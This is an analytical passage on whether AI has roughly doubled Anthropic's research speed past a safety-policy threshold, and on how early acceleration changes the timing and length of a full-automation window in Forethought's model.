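Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that statement gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

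In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

Under Forethought's definition, the window starts with ASARA, which multiplies research labour by 900. Cotra estimates a multiplier of about ten for Anthropic, so meeting the threshold isn't enough to start the window. But Davidson and Houlden also considered a definition that required only a tenfold increase, and by that definition the window may already have started.

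Forecasters have moved their dates for full automation closer. Lifland and colleagues now expect the "superhuman AI researcher" from their earlier forecasts in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but nearly all the methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

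Faster progress before ASARA could lengthen the window by using up easy improvements. Suppose ASARA needs a thousand times as much effective compute as today's best AI. At the old pace, this would take three years, with software and chips each supplying half the growth. If software improves three times as fast, it takes a year and a half, and software supplies three quarters of the growth. The extra software progress would lower r from 1.2 to about 1.07 under Forethought's rule for worsening returns. Three years of progress after ASARA would then take about ten months instead of seven in the median run.

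Early acceleration could also shorten the window, because progress may already be fast when ASARA arrives. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up starts at 2, but software at Anthropic may already be improving three times as fast as before, with people still doing much of the research. Unless easy improvements run out first, full automation should speed up progress by more than that. Removing values below 3 from the range raises its median from 8 to about 10, which would cut the seven months to six.

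These effects partly cancel out, and each is small compared with the effect on the starting date. In the same example, ASARA arrives a year and a half sooner, so people lose more preparation time before the window opens than they could gain or lose during it.
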